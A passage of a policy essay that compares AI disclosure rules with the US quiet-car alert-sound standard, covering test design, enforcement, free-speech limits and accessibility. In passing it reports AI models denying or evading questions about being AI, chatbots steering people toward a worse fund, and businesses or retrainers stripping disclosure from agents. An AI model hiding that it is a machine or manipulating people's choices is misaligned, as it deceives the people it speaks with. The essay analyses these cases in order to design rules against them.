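No single row would be conclusive. For example, buyers may keep a purchase out of inertia, and people who ignore accurate figures may distrust whoever supplied them.

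Whether a notice helps people also depends on what the machine does. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by just over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Telling people that the bank behind the chatbot had an interest in their choice did not weaken the chatbot's influence.

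Suppose a stronger notice halved the influence of every such chatbot, and let $q$ be the share of them that promote the better fund. Without the notice, the chatbots change the share of correct choices by about

$$20q - 30(1-q) = 50q - 30$$

percentage points. This is negative when $q$ is below 0.6, so halving it helps investors if fewer than 60% of the chatbots give good advice and hurts them if more do. A notice that made people resist bad advice more than good advice would help in either case. Researchers could look for that by randomising the notice and the quality of the advice in the same experiment.

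## Testing AI disclosure rules against the standard for quiet cars

Before NHTSA could set a numerical threshold for an alert sound, it had to decide who would be listening, from how far away and over how much street noise. Lawmakers writing AI disclosure rules face most of the same questions, but so far they have answered them without measurements. In 2015, Walsh compared AI with road vehicles by naming his proposed law after the red flag. The quiet-car standard is a more useful comparison because it includes a threshold, a test and a way to correct products that fail.

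| Question | Quiet cars | AI agents under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody notices? | A pedestrian steps in front of a car, or gives up crossing | A person trusts or concedes more than she would to a machine |
| Who is the reference listener? | A pedestrian, above all a blind one, in 55 dB(A) of street noise | An average member of the likely audience |
| What counts as noticing? | Hearing the car from 5, 11 or 19 metres, depending on its speed | No figure |
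| When is no signal necessary? | Above 30 km/h in the US, or 20 km/h under the UN rule | When almost no doubt remains that it is an AI |
| Who may switch it off? | No driver | Nobody, though a business often can |
| How uniform is it? | One sound for each model and trim in the US | Any clear wording |
| What limits excess? | 75 dB(A) under the UN rule, nothing in the US | Advice against too many notices |
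| How do regulators check? | Track tests and recalls | Inspections, complaints and fines |

### What people need to know, and by when

A pedestrian who hears a car travelling at 10 km/h from 5 metres away knows enough to stay on the kerb, and NHTSA could work out the required sound from that situation. An AI notice doesn't point to any particular action. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice should help people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust". But in the persuasion experiments, an AI label didn't change how easily people were persuaded.

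A regulator could make the aim more precise by choosing a decision that the notice should inform, such as whether a restaurant manager holds a table without a deposit or whether a supplier lowers a price. The agent would then have to identify itself early enough to give the person time to think before the agent asks for a commitment.

Congress also required more of an alert sound than most laws require of an AI notice. The sound has to convey a car's direction, location and operation as well as its presence. Listeners can tell where a conversation is heading from the principal's name and the purpose of the call, but not from "This is an AI." People who could read a chatbot's instructions shifted their views only about half as far as people who could not. The comparison with cars therefore supports the Commission's demand that agents name their principals, and suggests that they should state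 their purpose too.

In one respect, supporters of a mandate have a stronger case than the quiet-car campaigners had. Undisclosed AI callers make human callers less believable, whereas a silent car endangers people near it without making anyone doubt other cars. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who could meet hard-to-detect AI at any time may become suspicious by default, which takes continual mental effort. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* likewise argues that disclosure would preserve trust and make agents more accountable. Little of this harm falls on the companies and users behind the agents, so they have little reason to disclose voluntarily.

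### Which listener the rule protects

NHTSA set its sound levels for pedestrians who rely on hearing alone. If they can hear a car in time, most sighted people can too.

Under EU law, an AI agent's provider considers an average member of the audience when deciding whether the agent needs a notice. If the agent is likely to deal with the general public, the provider must consider children, older people and disabled people when deciding what form the notice takes. Considering these groups is closer to the car standard and better for third parties, because a large minority can miss a signal that an average person would notice.

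On the phone, the closest equivalent of a blind pedestrian is someone who is hard of hearing or doesn't speak the caller's language well. When Schneier and Raghavan posted samples of their proposed robotic voice on Schneier's blog, one reader with imperfect hearing found the strongest sample almost too garbled to understand. Several others thought the voices sounded like a bad connection rather than a robot. A handful of comments can't replace a listening test, but they suggest that a signal designed with ordinary listeners in mind could make speech harder to follow and harm the people who most need the signal.

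### What counts as a clear notice

The European Commission calls information clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from everything around it. A notice fails if people could easily miss it under normal conditions. These criteria are about as precise as "reasonably detect" was before NHTSA did its calculations.

The way Gausen and colleagues marked models' answers provides part of a sharper standard. They counted only an explicit statement that the speaker was an AI as disclosure. Outright denials failed, and so did evasions, such as one model's reply that the question was "kinda deep for me". They also separate what a system is from the role it plays. An agent may answer yes when asked whether it is a maths tutor, but not when asked whether it is human. An inspector could apply these rules to a recording of a call to establish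 what the agent disclosed, but not whether the person heard and understood it.

### When an agent needs no notice

NHTSA found the crossover speed by measuring how much noise cars make with their engines off. Tyres on asphalt will probably sound much the same in ten years, so the figure should still hold then. How easily people recognise an AI changes with every new voice model and with people's habits. A provider could measure this by leaving out the notice and counting how many people still recognise the AI, but it would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the voice.

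NHTSA left heavy vehicles and motorcycles out of the rule because it had too little information about either. It had tested an electric delivery van that made 64.5 dB(A) at 10 km/h, enough for pedestrians to hear it without a speaker, but declined to conclude from one van that heavy vehicles in general were loud enough. It had also tested two electric motorcycles, one of which did not reach the hearing threshold in any frequency band at any test speed.

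That was careful, but it did not protect pedestrians from quiet motorcycles. The EU instead covered every kind of agent that deals directly with people and left providers to prove that theirs is obviously an AI. This protects third parties better when evidence is scarce, because the company that wants the exemption has to pay for the measurement.

### Who can remove the signal

The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Relatively few companies build cars, and each must certify its models or submit them for approval. An owner who wants a silent car has to find the speaker and disconnect it. But a business can turn off an agent's disclosure with one sentence of instructions, and anyone with the right skills can retrain an open model not to disclose. The incentive to evade the rule is also stronger, since a car owner gains only a little quiet but a fraudster can make money from an AI that passes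 for a human.

US law bars carmakers, dealers and repair shops from disabling the alert sound. A similar rule for AI would bind providers and the businesses that use their agents, but it would not stop criminals. Gausen and colleagues give the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. The victim never thinks to ask whether the voice is an AI. Models that reliably disclosed they were AI when asked would still bring a modest benefit, because scammers would have to risk being asked or spend effort removing the behaviour.

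A disclosure rule could also make people less careful with callers who don't say they are AI. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 calls come from AI agents, and ten of those are fraudulent. If the 90 honest agents begin to identify themselves, 910 callers will still give no notice, including the ten AI fraudsters. The chance that a caller who gives no notice is an AI falls from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that the caller is an AI fraudster rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. Any public campaign about the rule should therefore make clear that a caller who gives no notice may still be a machine.

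The shibboleth rule that Stanford HAI proposes would require an autonomous AI to identify itself whenever any person or machine asks. It would work well as a backup to an opening notice, because people who join a call late or miss the first sentence could still ask.

### Recognisable but not excessive

People have to learn what an artificial hum means, so blind pedestrians asked for one consistent sound. Uniformity is less important for AI disclosures in plain words, because people already understand them. It still matters for icons and tones. The European Commission recommends using standard labels where they exist and keeping visual symbols the same across each provider's services.

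Gausen and colleagues considered a universal code phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI disclose that it is an AI. They rejected it because people who had never heard the phrase or didn't speak English would get less protection, small variations in the wording might not work, and attackers would know which response to remove. The better rule is to specify what an agent must disclose and let its provider choose the words.

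Warnings can also do harm by being too prominent, as a car's alert sound would if it drowned out the traffic. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* describes a federal court's decision to strike down a Californian law on AI-generated election content. The law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, in lettering that would have filled a phone's screen. The court held that such a disclaimer "would kill the joke".

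US vehicle regulators also have to consider annoyance. NHTSA cites an appeals court ruling that it must take account of public reaction when it judges whether safety equipment is practicable. The court's example was a device that stops a car from starting until people fasten their seat belts.

AI disclosure rules could limit excessive reminders by tying extra ones to risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* suggests limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations instead of repeating them on a fixed schedule. Someone asking for a recipe would then not see them, but an emotional conversation may also be the worst time to interrupt.

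### An illustrative test of a phone agent

In a hypothetical test, a regulator wants to know whether people recognise an AI agent when it phones small businesses. It recruits 200 people who answer the phone at work, 40 of them older or hard of hearing. They agree to receive test calls during one month but don't know when the calls will come or who will make them.

The agent begins, "This is an AI system calling for Café Lumière," which takes about four of the ten seconds that the regulator allows. Researchers interrupt each call after ten seconds and ask whether the caller was a person or a machine.

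If 195 of the 200 answer correctly, the rate is 97.5%. Another 200 people might do somewhat better or worse. A standard formula gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of people and $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\approx 0.94.$$

If the regulator wanted to be confident that at least 95% of people recognise the agent, this result would fall just short, even though the agent scored above 95%.

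The average could also hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose the 40 people who were older or hard of hearing made four of the five mistakes, and the other 160 made one. The smaller group's success rate would be 90%, with a lower bound of only about 77%. A regulator that took the blind pedestrian as its model would apply the pass mark to people who are older or hard of hearing, and would recruit about 200 of them.

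The test also needs human callers, because a notice that makes people suspect every caller would do harm. Suppose humans make another 200 calls and 20 of the people who answer mistake the caller for a machine, a false alarm rate of 10%. If AIs make one in ten calls outside the test, then in 1,000 calls people would recognise about 98 of the 100 AI callers and wrongly suspect 90 of the 900 humans, so nearly half of the callers they took for machines would be human. Some of the human callers in the test should use a speech synthesiser or read from a script, since they are probably the most likely to arouse suspicion.

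In a third set of calls, the agent would leave out its notice, which corresponds to driving a petrol car past the microphone with its engine off. If 190 out of 200 people recognised the machine anyway, the notice would be adding little, but if only 80 did, the notice would account for most of the recognition in the calls that included it.

### From one test to regular checks

Testing every agent on 200 people after every update would be slow and expensive. NHTSA considered a similar test for quiet cars in 2013, in which human listeners would decide whether each alert sound was recognisable as a vehicle. It chose acoustic measurements instead and used listeners only to calibrate its hearing model, after which a technician with microphones could check any car.

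An AI regulator could do the same. A panel of listeners would establish which wordings work, how early the notice must come and how fast the agent may speak. Software could then check recordings of an agent's calls against those limits.

The regulator should test the finished agent, not just the model inside it. NHTSA tests a whole vehicle rather than the loudspeaker on a workbench, so that it can judge any technology by its result. The experiments that ask language models about their identity are closer to workbench tests, because they can't show what happens once a business has added its own instructions and connected the agent to a phone line.

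Random failures are easier to catch in an agent than in a car. A track test would probably miss an alert that fails once in a hundred trips, but an inspector can have an agent make hundreds of calls to test numbers. If it omits its notice in one call out of a hundred, the chance of catching at least one failure in 300 calls is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

Faults can also be quicker to correct in AI agents than in cars. A provider that runs an agent on its own servers can update every copy there at once, whereas a carmaker that has to repair parts needs owners to bring in their cars. But a provider cannot update copies of an open model that people run on their own computers.

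EU inspectors can act without a complaint, but they have no agreed standard for deciding whether a phone agent complies. The EU's code of practice of June 2026 gives companies a recognised way to show that they mark AI-generated content and label deep fakes, but it doesn't cover the requirement that agents identify themselves.

Private lawsuits are another option. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Oregon will let individuals claim $1,000 for each violation of its law on companion chatbots, which includes a disclosure duty. Unlike a recall, a similar right for people who answer the phone would give restaurateurs a reason to keep records and report offenders. But it could also encourage companies to add needless notices to avoid being sued.

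### Does a notice compel speech?

In the United States, the most serious legal objection to mandatory disclosure is that the First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, has long opposed compelled speech and extends that opposition to AI systems.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts may apply to laws that require disclosure.

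| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law mostly survives |

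The last test has become harder to rely on. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, but he applied the middle test and warned that the developer xAI might still win its challenge. The case has gone to an appeals court.

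Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require disclosures that state facts, not judgments, and that relate to a product or service. "This is an AI system calling for Café Lumière" fits that advice because it is true, undisputed and part of a proposed transaction. A warning that the agent may try to manipulate the listener would be much harder to defend. But plain AI labels did little in the persuasion experiments, so the notice most likely to survive a challenge in an American court may have little effect on listeners.

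Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, accept that disclosure is reasonable for commercial bots but argue against requiring it of every bot. Their best example is an artist whose account leaves readers wondering whether a person or a program writes its stories. That uncertainty is part of the work, and a label would remove it. They also argue that a law covering every bot will restrict harmless speech, while a law that singles out commercial or political bots is not content-neutral, which makes it harder to defend as a rule about only the manner of speaking.

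A mandate limited to agents that book, buy, sell or negotiate avoids most of this problem, because such agents mainly propose transactions and courts protect commercial speech less than artistic or political speech. *I Smell a Bot*, an article on California's 2018 bot law, also recommends widening the law's commercial part to make it look less like an attack on political speech. However, the limited mandate would not cover a bot that argues about politics without selling anything.

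Courts do not reject every compulsory statement about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that one judge dismissed a complaint about having to certify whether AI had helped draft court filings, calling the complaint "without merit". But that ruling only weakly supports a general mandate, because judges have much more control over documents in their own courts than legislators have over conversations.

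### Anonymity

Disclosing that an account is a bot doesn't reveal who runs it, but enforcing a disclosure rule might. Lamo and Calo point out that someone wrongly accused of running a bot may have to reveal his name to prove he is human. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* adds that people already abuse platforms' reporting tools to silence opponents, including Black Lives Matter activists. If the law made platforms act on reports of suspected bots, many would remove the accounts instead of investigating. Journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence would be especially at risk, since some rely on pseudonyms for safety.

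Regulators could avoid this problem by enforcing AI disclosure rules the way NHTSA enforces the car standard. NHTSA tests vehicles before or after sale and deals with manufacturers, so nobody has to stop drivers and ask them to prove anything. An AI regulator could likewise test commercial agents and fine their providers, without ordering platforms to investigate individual accounts or unmask their users. This approach would miss home-made bots.

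That answer doesn't help people who want an agent to make an anonymous enquiry, such as a tenant with a question for a landlord. EU digital identity wallets, which the European Commission mentions, could help them. The wallets can hold electronic certificates that verify an agent's identity and what it may do on someone's behalf. The Commission does not propose withholding that person's name, but a certificate could in principle confirm that the agent acts for an identifiable person and reveal the name only if something goes wrong. For a simple enquiry, that would give the landlord most of what she needs.

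### People who speak through AI

A rule that every synthetic voice must be introduced as an AI would make people who type their words into a speech device say falsely that they are AIs.

Badly drafted laws could easily have this effect. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites a US Senate bill aimed at any automated process "intended to impersonate or replicate human activity online", which, as worded, covered voice-to-text software. A platform that looks for bots by studying mouse movements and keystrokes may also wrongly flag disabled people who dictate their posts. Since many platforms ban bots, these people could lose their accounts.

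Disclosure rules should depend on who decides what to communicate. The EU guidelines already exclude automated translation and transcription tools, as well as messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. The same reasoning should apply to a speech synthesiser, and to a device that suggests three replies and speaks the one its user selects, because the user has chosen the words.

The harder case is someone who cannot use the phone and sends an agent to make the call alone. The agent's disclosure is accurate, but the person who answers may hang up on hearing it. Having the agent explain that it is calling for a disabled person might help, but would reveal private medical information to a stranger. It would be better to protect these calls than to let agents conceal that they are machines. Equality law could require businesses to accept agents that identify themselves, or to offer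 another practical way to book. Regulators should also count how often people hang up on these agents, because a rule that informs restaurants but shuts out disabled customers would need changing.

### Regulating what agents do

Legislators could instead forbid harmful conduct, whether a person or a machine commits it. A fake booking costs a restaurant the same either way. Conduct rules also apply to machines that identify themselves. Lamo and Calo note that a large group of labelled bots can still make a politician look popular or flood a discussion with abuse, because these harms come from the number of bots. *I Smell a Bot* also urges lawmakers to move beyond transparency.

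Some of these rules already exist. The law firm Perkins Coie says that using an undisclosed bot may count as an unfair or deceptive practice in the United States, even where no law specifically requires disclosure. The risk is greater if the bot uses a human-sounding name or if customers are paying for contact with people, as on a dating app. Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick.

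However, conduct rules mostly work after the event, and they depend on somebody discovering the deception. Careless driving was already illegal before cars became quiet, but that law did not help a blind person at the kerb decide when to cross. Similarly, a law against fraud does not help a supplier on the phone judge how far to trust the voice asking for a discount. EU law uses both approaches, as its consumer rules already forbid misleading commercial practices and the Commission treats the AI notice as an addition to them.

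Which approach helps more depends on the harm. A notice is useful when a person must make a decision during the conversation. A restaurant troubled by resellers' bots on a booking site would gain more from deposits and a limit on how many tables each customer can reserve.
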